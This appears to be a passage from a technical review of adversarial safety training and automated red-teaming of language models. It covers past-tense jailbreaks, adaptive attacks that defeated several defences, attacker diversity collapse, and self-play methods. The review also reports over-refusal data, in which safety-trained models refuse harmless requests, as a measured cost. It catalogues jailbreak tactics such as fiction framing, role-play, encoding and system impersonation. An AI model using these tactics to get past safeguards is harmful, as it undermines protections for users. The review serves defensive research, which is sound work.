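Howe and colleagues also measured what the extra training was worth to the defender. Let $D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training, and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to reach an ASR of 2%. On a graph with logarithmic axes the relation was roughly a straight line, which means that

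$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad 0<s<1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, quadrupling the training would only double the effort an attacker needs. $s$ was below 1 for every model size, so attackers could keep pace by increasing their effort more slowly than the developer increased training. Larger models were harder to attack at a given level of training, and the researchers think defenders could gain the advantage if that trend continues, though this is an extrapolation from fairly small classifiers.

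### How far protection carries over to other attacks

Training on attacks can improve a model's resistance much more against attacks like those it was trained on than against others. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,000 attacks from a generator that writes requests in the voice of invented characters, such as an engineer or a pharmacist. On harder attacks from the same generator, the ASR per attempt fell from 70.37% to 0.37%. On ReNeLLM attacks, which were not in the training data, it fell from 44.55% to 19.35%. On CodeChameleon, which hides requests in encrypted code, it rose slightly, from 2.56% to 3.66%. The model had little room to improve on CodeChameleon because it already resisted most of those attacks, but it had much more room to improve on ReNeLLM.

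A very small change to a request can sometimes get past a model's refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 1% of the direct requests. A single past-tense rewording worked for 57% of the requests, and at least one of 20 rewordings worked for 88%. With 20 future-tense rewordings, at least one worked for 61%.

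Adversarial training against another family of attacks did not prevent past-tense rewording from working. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, went from complying with 23% of requests to 98% when they were put in the past tense. GCG strings that researchers had optimised on a different model worked for 47% of requests on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on GPT-4o, according to another judge. Later training had apparently made GPT-4o resistant to these GCG strings but not to past-tense requests.

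The model's earlier refusal training had left this gap, but it was easy to close once someone had noticed it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. In three of the four versions they trained, the ASR within 20 tries fell from 74% to 2% or less. Past-tense rewording then became a known tactic and is one of the six in *TRIDENT*, where training on it alone gave no protection against personas.

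Resistance seems to carry over less to attacks that differ more from those used in training. Howe and colleagues found that classifiers trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker search that likewise adds a string to the end of the text. When they moved GCG's string to nine tenths of the way through the text without changing the search method, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. Li and colleagues found a similar reliance on position in models trained against prompt injection.

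Filters show a similar pattern, except on jailbreaks that appeal to ethics. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trained a small language model to recognise jailbreaks, each time leaving out one type and then testing the model on that type. Performance dropped most on appeals to ethics, the type whose meaning was furthest from the others. Some of the variation between types comes from differences in training set size, since leaving out a common type removes more data.

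The exception is AdvGuard, a filter against attacks that try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), its developers repeatedly trained it on three attack families and tested it on a fourth. It caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks and raised no false alarms, which is strong evidence that learning from some families can be enough to stop another.

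The same result may not hold elsewhere. All four families had the same narrow goal, so the filter could recognise attempts to extract hidden instructions without having learned much about the tactics. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from the same collection. Fomin's experiments showed that a classifier can do well by recognising where a prompt came from, and holding out only the attacks does not rule that out. The test also used ready-made attacks, so it does not show how the filter would fare against someone trying to get round it.

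### The cost in refused harmless requests

Adding attacks to the training data can make a model safer by making it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on four training sets, which contained the same 394 past-tense attacks and differed only in the number of ordinary conversations. They then checked how many of 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics each model refused.

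The original model refused 3% of harmless requests. When attacks made up 2% of the training set, which implies about 19,300 ordinary conversations, the model refused 6% of harmless requests, and past-tense attacks still worked for 24% of harmful ones. With attacks at 5%, or about 7,500 ordinary conversations, the attacks stopped working, but the model refused 22% of harmless requests. At 30%, or about 900 ordinary conversations, it refused 61%, with no further gain in safety. The number of attacks was the same in every training set, so the extra refusals came from the attacks' larger share of the data.

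Besides ordinary conversations, training on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks can also reduce unnecessary refusals. These prompts might use role-play or coded language to ask something innocent. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model trained on both harmful and harmless prompts refused 1.6% of these lookalikes, compared with 54.4% for a model trained only on the harmful ones. However, the model trained only on harmful prompts let through 0.2% of real attacks from the same source, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on both.

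A more conventional test, using harmless prompts that merely contain alarming words, would have missed most of this problem, because the two models refused similar shares of those prompts (10.0% and 8.8%). The model trained only on harmful prompts had apparently learned to refuse prompts based on their jailbreak style alone. Training on harmless prompts in the same style broke that association.

Adding attack data often increases over-refusal, but the increase can be small or absent. Peng and colleagues adjusted their filter's threshold to hold its refusal rate steady, and after training on a thousand imitations per strategy, the filter refused only slightly more ordinary queries than before. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* found no systematic difference in over-refusal between smaller and larger attack sets. The risk of over-refusal is much greater when a developer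 adds attacks without harmless counterparts, and a model that over-refuses would still score well on a test that reports only the ASR.

### Why a score of 2% could hide a failure rate of 96%

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked three defences that rely on training against attacks generated in advance. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. All the attacks on HarmBench succeeded against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to divert its internal processing away from harmful output. StruQ, which is meant to stop injected text from changing a model's task, failed in every case they tested.

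The attacks relied on existing ideas. Against Meta SecAlign, the team used a genetic search in which a language model made the changes. Against the other two, it trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. Many of the successful texts were written to look like instructions from the system. The developers had trained their defences on a mixture of rule-based and optimised attacks, but this ordinary kind of impersonation still worked.

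The low score on the fixed test was not wrong. It answered an easier question. Suppose a benchmark has $m$ scenarios and supplies one attack, $a_j$, for each. Let $w_j(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ works in scenario $j$ and 0 if it does not. The fixed test and the adaptive attack then measure

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j(a_j), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{a\in S_j} w_j(a),$$

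where $S_j$ is the set of attacks that the search tries in scenario $j$. The fixed test asks whether one particular text works. The adaptive attack needs only one success among all the texts it tries, and it chooses later texts in the light of earlier failures.

Repeated tries alone can raise the adaptive rate far above the success rate of a single try. If each new text had an independent 2% chance of working, 160 tries would succeed in about 96% of scenarios. This calculation does not model what happened to Meta SecAlign, because real attempts are not independent and the search uses feedback from earlier ones.

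Another weakness of fixed lists is that their attacks worked on some earlier model, and developers have since trained on the same or similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that existing lists are so limited that defences easily overfit to them, while real attackers can use attacks outside them. In their experience, a defence that almost no public benchmark attack gets past often turns out to be one of the easier ones to defeat.

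The 96% rate also needs careful interpretation, because the team deliberately gave its attackers a large budget. It wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Training can make a model harder to break without making it secure. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues found that an attack using about a millionth of the computation spent on pretraining succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training. After a small amount of training, an attack with the same budget succeeded less than 10% of the time. More computation still brought the success rate back up, so the training helps much less against a determined attacker than against a casual one.

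Nasr and colleagues compare their results with a decade of work on image classifiers. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of altered images also scored well, but their scores collapsed under adaptive attack. They became meaningfully resistant only when researchers generated attacks throughout training, against the current version of the model, and even then they resisted only the kinds of attack used in training.

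## Why do automated attackers repeat themselves, and what makes them vary?

Generating new attacks throughout training helps most if the attacks keep changing. Models trained by reinforcement learning to attack other models tend to settle on a few methods that work. Perez and colleagues saw this narrowing in 2022, when one word appeared in most of their attacker's questions. In 2026, researchers measured the narrowing in larger models and looked for its cause.

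### How rewarding success leads to repetition

An attacker learns by the same kind of reinforcement learning as a defended model, but it earns a reward when the defended model gives a harmful answer. It writes a group of attacks aimed at one goal, such as getting help with a phishing email, and a judge marks the ones that worked. The update then makes the attacker more likely to write the successful attacks and less likely to write the failed ones. The next group therefore contains more attacks like the earlier successes.

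Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, set out the objective that such an attacker maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$R(y)$ scores how harmful the defended model's answer $y$ is. The second term measures how far the attacker $\pi$ has moved from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The penalty is meant to keep the attacks readable. Neither term rewards the attacker for finding a second method once the first one works.

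The best possible attacker under this objective has a known form. It writes attack $x$ with probability

$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\bar R(x)/\beta},$$

where $\bar R(x)$ is the attack's average reward. Suppose the original model puts one attack in ten inside a piece of fiction. Fiction succeeds 60% of the time and every other approach succeeds 50% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best attacker uses fiction in 23% of its attacks. If $\beta$ is 0.02, it uses fiction in 94%, although the other approaches still work half the time.

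A larger $\beta$ preserves variety but limits what the attacker can learn. In this example, the average success rate rises to only 52% when $\beta$ is 0.1, compared with 59% when it is 0.02. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, a heavier penalty also made the attacks more varied but much less effective.

Real training stops short of this optimum, but sampling adds to the problem. If an approach falls to 1% of the attacker's output, 85% of groups of 16 attacks will not include it. The attacker then gets few chances to relearn it, even if the defended model has become more vulnerable to it.

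### AdvGRPO and two remedies that failed

Bullwinkel and colleagues reported narrowing in AdvGRPO, a system they built at Microsoft and described in June 2026. AdvGRPO uses co-training, in which the attacker and the defended model take turns learning from each other. The team co-trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against attackers of two sizes, then tested it on four collections of attacks. The table gives the ASR per prompt and includes AdvGame, an earlier co-training method with a different learning rule.

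| Test set | Before training | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 10.3% |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO removed 93% of successful attacks on WildGuardTest but only 39% on DAN. The researchers suggest that the attacker's narrow output may explain the weakness on DAN, whose jailbreaks differ from the ones the attacker wrote. The weakness also appeared in three shorter runs with different random seeds, which averaged 22.9% on DAN.

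AdvGame's better result shows that co-training can protect a model of this size against DAN more effectively. It is unclear whether variety caused the improvement, because the methods differ in several ways and the team did not compare how varied the two methods' attackers were.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to prevent narrowing, in separate runs against a fixed GPT-4.1 model. Both act on token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. The first adds a reward for higher entropy in the first five tokens of an attack, which largely determine the attack's approach. Entropy stayed moderate when this reward's maximum weight was 0.1. At 0.15, the reward dominated training and the attacks became incoherent.

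The second remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization, rescales each token's contribution to the update so that total entropy neither rises nor falls. It kept entropy stable and left the ASR per attempt at 84%, but the attacks were about as similar as before. The entropy reward made the attacks slightly more varied and reduced the ASR to 73%.

The researchers read the attacks and found that the attacker trained without either remedy almost always asked for help with a thriller or crime novel. The second remedy mostly changed the phrasing. The entropy reward added documentaries, screenplays, training courses and security consultancies, but these also put the harmful request in a harmless-looking fictional or professional setting. There are many ways to word a request about a thriller, so token entropy can stay high even when every attack relies on the same idea.

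### How much variety the attacker loses

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) reproduced the narrowing in November with a different defended model, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. The attacker started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the larger AdvGRPO attacker. In each of three runs, the attacker received 24 updates and the defended model received 12. The reward depended only on whether an attack succeeded.

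To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals after every update. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the distance between two attacks could be calculated. Attack diversity retention (ADR) compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_{b} d_b(u)}{\sum_{b} d_b(0)}$$

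Here, $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between pairs of attacks written for goal $b$ after $u$ updates. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and an ADR of 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread.

The three runs ended with an ADR of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. By then, the share of goals for which the attacker's first attempt worked had risen from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. A developer watching only the success rate would have seen a steadily improving attacker. In two runs, variety, as measured by ADR, rose well above its initial level, to 1.41 and 1.66, before it fell.

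Part of the later fall in measured variety comes from longer attacks. The embedding model placed long texts closer together even before training, and in two runs the attacks roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided to stop the runs after seeing variety drop below the study's threshold of 0.75, which could make the final figures look somewhat more decisive than they are.

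ADR also does not reflect differences in the attacker's choice of method. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven broad families, one of which presents the request as fiction or a hypothetical question. By the last update, this family made up 79% of successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, where three other families each made up 17% to 30%. Both runs ended with an ADR of 0.63, even though the first attacker mostly used one family and the third repeated itself within several.

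### Where in the loop the narrowing begins

One possible cause of repetition is that the defended model learns to resist some attacks, leaving fewer for the attacker to use. A second November study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested this by freezing the defended model in one run and training it alongside the attacker in another. A third run also trained both models together but halved the attacker's learning rate. The table gives the ADR after 12 and 24 attacker updates.

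| Run | After 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen defended model | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Co-trained defended model | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Co-trained, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacker's attacks became less varied even when the defended model never changed. Co-training seems to have only delayed this loss of variety, though after 12 updates it would have looked like a solution to most of the problem.

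The size of the delay is uncertain because Tava ran each setting only once. The first two runs had identical settings until the defended model's first update, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 at that point, so some of the large gap after 12 updates could be chance. The defended model also received only about 12 small optimisation steps per update, and heavier training might have had a different effect.

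The evidence suggests that rewarding success makes automated attackers repeat themselves. After the first round of generation, before the reward had changed the attacker, successful attacks were already more alike than the attacks as a whole. Across the runs, the average distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the distance between all valid attacks. Making successes more likely would therefore tend to make the attacks more alike overall.

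New attacks also succeeded more often when they resembled earlier successes. Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack from the previous round for the same goal. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one's success rate was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than if it had failed. The difference was about the same in all three runs, including the one with a frozen defended model, and about the same just after an update to the defended model as between updates.

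Late in the co-trained run, one four-word opening appeared in 83% to 88% of the training attacks. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, almost the same gap as in the fiction example. The attacker had mostly stopped using other openings, even though they still worked more than half the time.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Tava did not change the reward or measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the first study's runs, families overrepresented among successes in one round were hardly more likely to grow in the next. In one of those runs, the mix of families became more balanced while attacks within each family became more similar. The process may act on patterns much narrower than the seven families, such as particular openings.

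Tava also found little support for the idea that the attacks narrowed because each update used at most 512 of them, or because a few updates were very large. The attacks used were about as varied as those left out, and the run with half the learning rate narrowed without any very large updates. Both studies used one pair of small models, single-message attacks, one automated judge and one embedding model, so larger systems could narrow at a different rate.

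### What diversity scores miss

Wording is the easiest kind of variety to measure. Self-BLEU, a common score, measures how many short word sequences an attack shares with the others. Tava used a related measure based on three-word sequences, in which a greater distance means fewer shared sequences. The average distance between attacks on the same goal was already 0.95 out of a possible 1 after the first update, and it hardly changed during training, even though the ADR fell by almost half.

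Embeddings capture more of a text's meaning, but much of that meaning is the harmful goal. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model combine 50 harmful goals with known jailbreak strategies, then measured how similar the resulting prompts were. In one comparison, prompts with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy reduced this only to 0.65, whereas changing the goal reduced it to 0.35. An attacker can therefore get a high embedding-based diversity score by applying one trick to many subjects.

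To correct for this, Song and colleagues use a mathematical projection that removes information about the goal from each embedding. On one list of goals, the correction lowered the diversity score of an attacker called ADV-LLM from 0.30 to 0.004, because almost all of its apparent variety had come from the goals the researchers gave it. The score of the team's own attacker fell only from 0.37 to 0.36.

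ADR avoids most of this problem because it compares only attacks on the same goal. But differences in strategy account for a small part of the remaining distance between attacks. Length and phrasing also contribute, so a modest change in ADR is hard to interpret without reading some of the attacks.

Counting distinct strategies is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the count depends on how finely someone divides the strategies. It also depends on the number of successful attacks, because an attacker with more of them has more chances to show a rare strategy. Song and colleagues therefore compare attackers at equal numbers of successes, as ecologists do when comparing species counts from samples of different sizes.

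### Keeping the best attack in every category

An archive prevents an automated attacker from narrowing to a few kinds of attack by storing each kind separately. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten categories of harm by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination.

The search picks an attack from one cell and a different cell as its destination. It might take a role-play attack about planning a crime and ask a language model to turn it into an attack about fraud that relies on misspellings. If the new attack is too similar to its parent, the search discards it. Otherwise, the defended model answers both the new attack and the one already in the destination cell, a judge decides which answer is more harmful, and the attack that produced that answer stays in the cell. The search chooses cells with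 weak attacks more often, so it doesn't keep improving the ones that already work.

A very successful thriller attack can take over its own cell, but it cannot displace a cipher or misspelling attack elsewhere in the grid. It can still help fill other cells, because a good attack on one subject often needs only small changes to work on another. Versions of the search that ignored earlier attacks, or changed attacks only within their own cell, did worse. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the 100 attacks in the archive worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked on two less resistant models.

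The attacks in the archive differ in method as well as wording, but people chose the methods. The researchers listed the ten styles in advance and wrote examples of each to guide the language model. The grid guarantees a search in every listed category, but it has no separate cell for an attack that fits none of them.

### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues instead changed the attacker's reward. They kept the original objective and added two terms:

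$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which makes the attacker's output more random. Each $B_i$ is a novelty reward, equal to the negative of the similarity between attack $x$ and all the attacks written earlier in training. One version measures similarity by shared word sequences, and another by the distance between embeddings. The weights $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_i$ set how much each term counts.

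Unlike the entropy bonus, the novelty rewards depend on what the attacker has already tried. An attacker can choose randomly among the same ten attacks forever and still have fairly high entropy. With a novelty reward, an attack earns less each time it is repeated, so the attacker eventually gets more reward by writing a different one.

In a first test, a 137-million-parameter attacker added a few words to movie reviews to make another model of the same size continue them offensively. The novelty rewards made the attacks much more varied without reducing their success. In tests on instruction-following models, they improved both variety and success. A rival method that rewarded variety in the target's answers did not make the attacks as varied, perhaps because repeating known attacks can still draw many different answers.

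Both novelty rewards can favour superficial changes. The attacker can raise the word-sequence reward by paraphrasing and the embedding reward by changing the subject. It was free to change the subject because nobody had assigned it a harmful goal. Song and colleagues point out that diversity scores for such attackers do not distinguish new topics from new ways of attacking.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) addressed the second problem. According to Song and colleagues, the method gives the attacker a specific goal and removes the goal's contribution to the embedding before measuring how similar the attacks are. The attacker then gains much less from changing the subject, but it can still get the reward by changing a character or setting while keeping the same trick.

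### Rewarding rare strategies as well as new content

Song and colleagues' method, CoFiBreak, adds a reward for attacks that use strategies rare in the rest of their group. The attacker writes multi-turn conversations. A language model labels each turn with any of seven strategies the turn uses, such as gradual escalation, role-play or encoding, and must quote the passage that supports each label.

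For an attack that uses only strategy $k$, the reward is $-\ln \bar p_k$, where $\bar p_k$ is that strategy's average share in the group. If role-play has a share of 80% and encoding 5%, a role-play attack gets a reward of 0.22 and an encoding attack gets 3.0. Training compares rewards within the group, so the encoding attack becomes more likely even if both are equally harmful.

This is the coarse part of the method. The fine part removes the goal from the embeddings and rewards attacks that are far from the nearest attack in the group and from similar attacks earlier in training. It is meant to stop the attacker from using the same character and setting every time it chooses role-play. In a test on 30 goals, the diversity score fell from 0.26 to 0.18 without the fine part and to 0.24 without the coarse part.

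An attacker could also collect diversity rewards by writing strange attacks that never work. To prevent this, CoFiBreak rewards diversity only in attacks whose effectiveness score exceeds 0.45 out of 1. When the team lowered the threshold to zero, the diversity score rose to 0.32, but the share of goals for which the first attempt worked fell from 67% to 41%.

CoFiBreak was compared mainly with SEMA, a similar attacker rewarded only for success. On the goals in AdvBench, CoFiBreak's diversity score was about twice SEMA's. Variety can help an attacker succeed against models it didn't train against, but it didn't help with every model. CoFiBreak trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, yet at least one of its ten attempts worked on Claude Opus 4.6 for 71% of the goals, compared with 24% for SEMA. On GPT-5 mini, SEMA did better on the same goals, with 27% against CoFiBreak's 20%.

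Song and colleagues also counted strategies using a dictionary of 397 entries that they had not used in training. At equal numbers of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2 times as many of these strategies as SEMA on three recent models. This is good evidence that the variety goes beyond wording, but the entries are much narrower than attack families, so it does not mean that CoFiBreak found twice as many underlying ideas. The researchers also note that CoFiBreak's fixed list of seven strategies cannot take in new ones as they appear.

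### Choosing better combinations of known tactics

Another approach leaves the attacking model unchanged and learns which instructions to give it. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tactics and harmful requests collected for WildTeaming, which combined them at random. There are more than 670 million ways to pair one of the 50,500 requests with just one of the 13,311 tactics, and random sampling doesn't use the pairs that work to guide later choices.

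The team at the bank Capital One trained a very small neural network to choose among 500 random combinations at each attempt. The network estimates each combination's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then draws a random score for each combination from its range of plausible values and uses the combination with the highest score. A combination with a very uncertain estimate sometimes gets a high score, so the system keeps exploring. The system never reuses a combination that has worked.

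One setting controls how widely the scores vary and therefore how much the system explores. The team tested a cautious version that explores widely and an aggressive version that concentrates on what has worked. The table compares both with random combination over 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B.

| | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR per attempt | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Different harmful requests in successful attacks | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
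| Different tactics in successful attacks | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The aggressive version produced five times as many successes as random combination but covered only about a fifth more requests, and its attacks were more alike. This is the same narrowing as before, although blocking successful combinations limits it. The cautious version lost most of the extra successes but covered the most requests, and its attacks were about as varied as those from random combination.

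The tactics are less varied than their number suggests. Zymet and colleagues grouped the 1,414 tactics that worked for the cautious version into nine families, including fiction, role-play and disguised wording. A trade-press article, Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, points out that these families match the categories already in the source collection. The method finds a model's known kinds of weakness more efficiently. Its combinations may be new, but their components come from attacks that people had already shared online.

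### Whether varied attackers produce safer models

A more varied attacker should be more useful for adversarial training, given that Wu and colleagues got better protection from six tactics than from one. There is less direct evidence that the remedies improve training. Samvelyan and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on Rainbow Teaming's attacks became more resistant to unseen attacks and to further rounds of the same search, without becoming less helpful. But the further rounds mostly test familiar styles, because the search works from a preset list. The results for novelty rewards, CoFiBreak and adaptive combination cover only how often the attacks work and how much they differ.

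Bullwinkel and colleagues propose several changes to co-training that would test the link more directly. One is to reward the attacker for strategies absent from earlier attacks. Giving it several sets of instructions during training would be simpler. Training it against a varied pool of defended models might also help. They also suggest adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defended model's training, which could protect it from attacks like those in DAN even if the attacker keeps writing thrillers.

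## Does training against an attacker that keeps learning avoid the plateau?

A fixed attack set stops being useful once the defended model resists almost everything in it. A learning attacker can respond by writing different attacks, so the model should always have something left to learn. In experiments so far, training against a learning attacker has made models more resistant than training on fixed sets, and OpenAI's GPT-Red shows that it works at a large scale. The gains are clearest against the kinds of attack the attacker itself writes.

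### Training against the worst attack instead of the average one

The idea comes from work on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

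Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss.

Training on a fixed attack set minimizes the average loss rather than the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.01 on 99 attacks and a loss of 3 on one other. The average is only 0.04, so training looks almost finished, but the worst case is still 3. Min-max training concentrates on that one attack. Once the model resists it, the attacker searches again against the new weights.

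If the worst-case loss is small for an image, no allowed change can fool the model on that image. This guarantee covers only the changes in $S$, the set of allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues allowed small changes to each pixel, so their guarantee would not cover a rotated image.

They could also solve the attacker's problem fairly well. For several images, they started a gradient search from 100,000 random points, and the searches all ended at similar losses, which suggests that gradient methods were not missing attacks that were much stronger. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best model still recognised more than 89% of handwritten digits, but only 46% of a harder set of small photographs.

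Language models lack both of these advantages. Nobody can specify every text that a real attacker might write, and no known search reliably finds the worst one. Researchers therefore train a second model to write the attacks:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid g)}\big[\ell(\theta;\,a)\big]$$

The attacker $\pi_\phi$ has weights $\phi$ and writes an attack $a$ for each goal $g$. This formula replaces the worst possible attack with the attacks that the attacker tends to write. If the attacker presents every request as part of a thriller story, its attacks are a poor substitute for the worst possible one, however long training continues.

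Even an imperfect attacker can restore the training signal that a fixed set of attacks loses. If the attacker finds attacks that work half the time, more than 99% of groups of eight answers contain both safe and unsafe ones, compared with about 8% for attacks that work 1% of the time.

### One model playing both sides

Self-play originally meant that a program learned a game such as chess by playing against itself. In safety training, it means that an attacker and a defended model learn by playing against each other. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used one language model for both roles in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*.

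Self-RedTeam gives a model a request and asks it, as attacker, to write a disguised version. The same model then answers that version as defender, under different instructions. Before each turn, it reasons in text hidden from the other role. A separate judge model labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. Half of the original requests are harmless, so the model cannot win as defender by refusing everything.

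The core of this game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The researchers prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, so the defender can guarantee at least zero by always refusing. If it gave a harmful answer to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the defender's score below zero. The defender would then do better by refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

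In this proof, the attacker can use any prompt, and an answer counts as harmful if the judge scores it below zero. A real attacker finds only some prompts, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

They also compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. In some runs they added ordinary chat examples to preserve the model's conversational quality. The table gives the ASR per prompt.

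| Test set | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play | Fixed attacks, with chat data | Self-play, with chat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

The model trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless on those attacks but did worse on the outside tests. Self-play should avoid this plateau, and without chat data it cut the remaining failures by roughly half or more. But without chat data, both methods badly damaged the model's ordinary conversation, so a developer would probably want the versions trained with chat data. Self-play's advantage was smaller in those versions and disappeared on DAN. Self-play also used about 50% more training samples, which may explain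 some of the difference.

Self-RedTeam's attacker was more varied than one trained against a fixed model, which used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. Tava's small experiments had suggested that a changing opponent only delays narrowing. Self-RedTeam's results are more encouraging, but a changing opponent was not enough by itself, because self-play without the hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks.

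Training helped less against attacks spread over a conversation. X-Teaming, which plans its attack over several messages, achieved 76% to 88% of its goals on three Qwen models before self-play and 62% to 80% afterward. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes only single messages, so the defended model was never trained against gradual attacks.

### Separate models with different aims

AdvGame, the co-training method that did better than AdvGRPO against DAN, uses two separate models. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that sharing weights is a mistake, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe to release.

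AdvGame trains the attacker in a game that is not zero-sum. When the original request is harmful, the attacker wins by getting a helpful answer. When the request is harmless, it wins by getting the model to avoid answering. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would win whenever the defended model did badly, so it could win by making the model produce gibberish. Gibberish meets neither of AdvGame's win conditions, so the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful.

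On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, AdvGame reduced the attack success rate per prompt on HarmBench from 31.6% to 4.7%, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. It beat Self-RedTeam on all four test sets with Qwen and on three of four with Llama 3.1 8B. The exception was DAN, where the Llama model trained with AdvGame still failed 42.0% of the time, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame also reduced the Llama model's compliance with harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks from 98.8% to 69.9%.

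Paulus and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether the attacker needs to keep learning. In one version, the attacker learned the required output format but not which attacks worked. It still wrote new attacks throughout training, so the attack set was not fixed. The table gives the ASR per prompt for the Qwen model.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
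| Attacker that does not learn | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Attacker that learns | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Learning attacker, judge scores single answers | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
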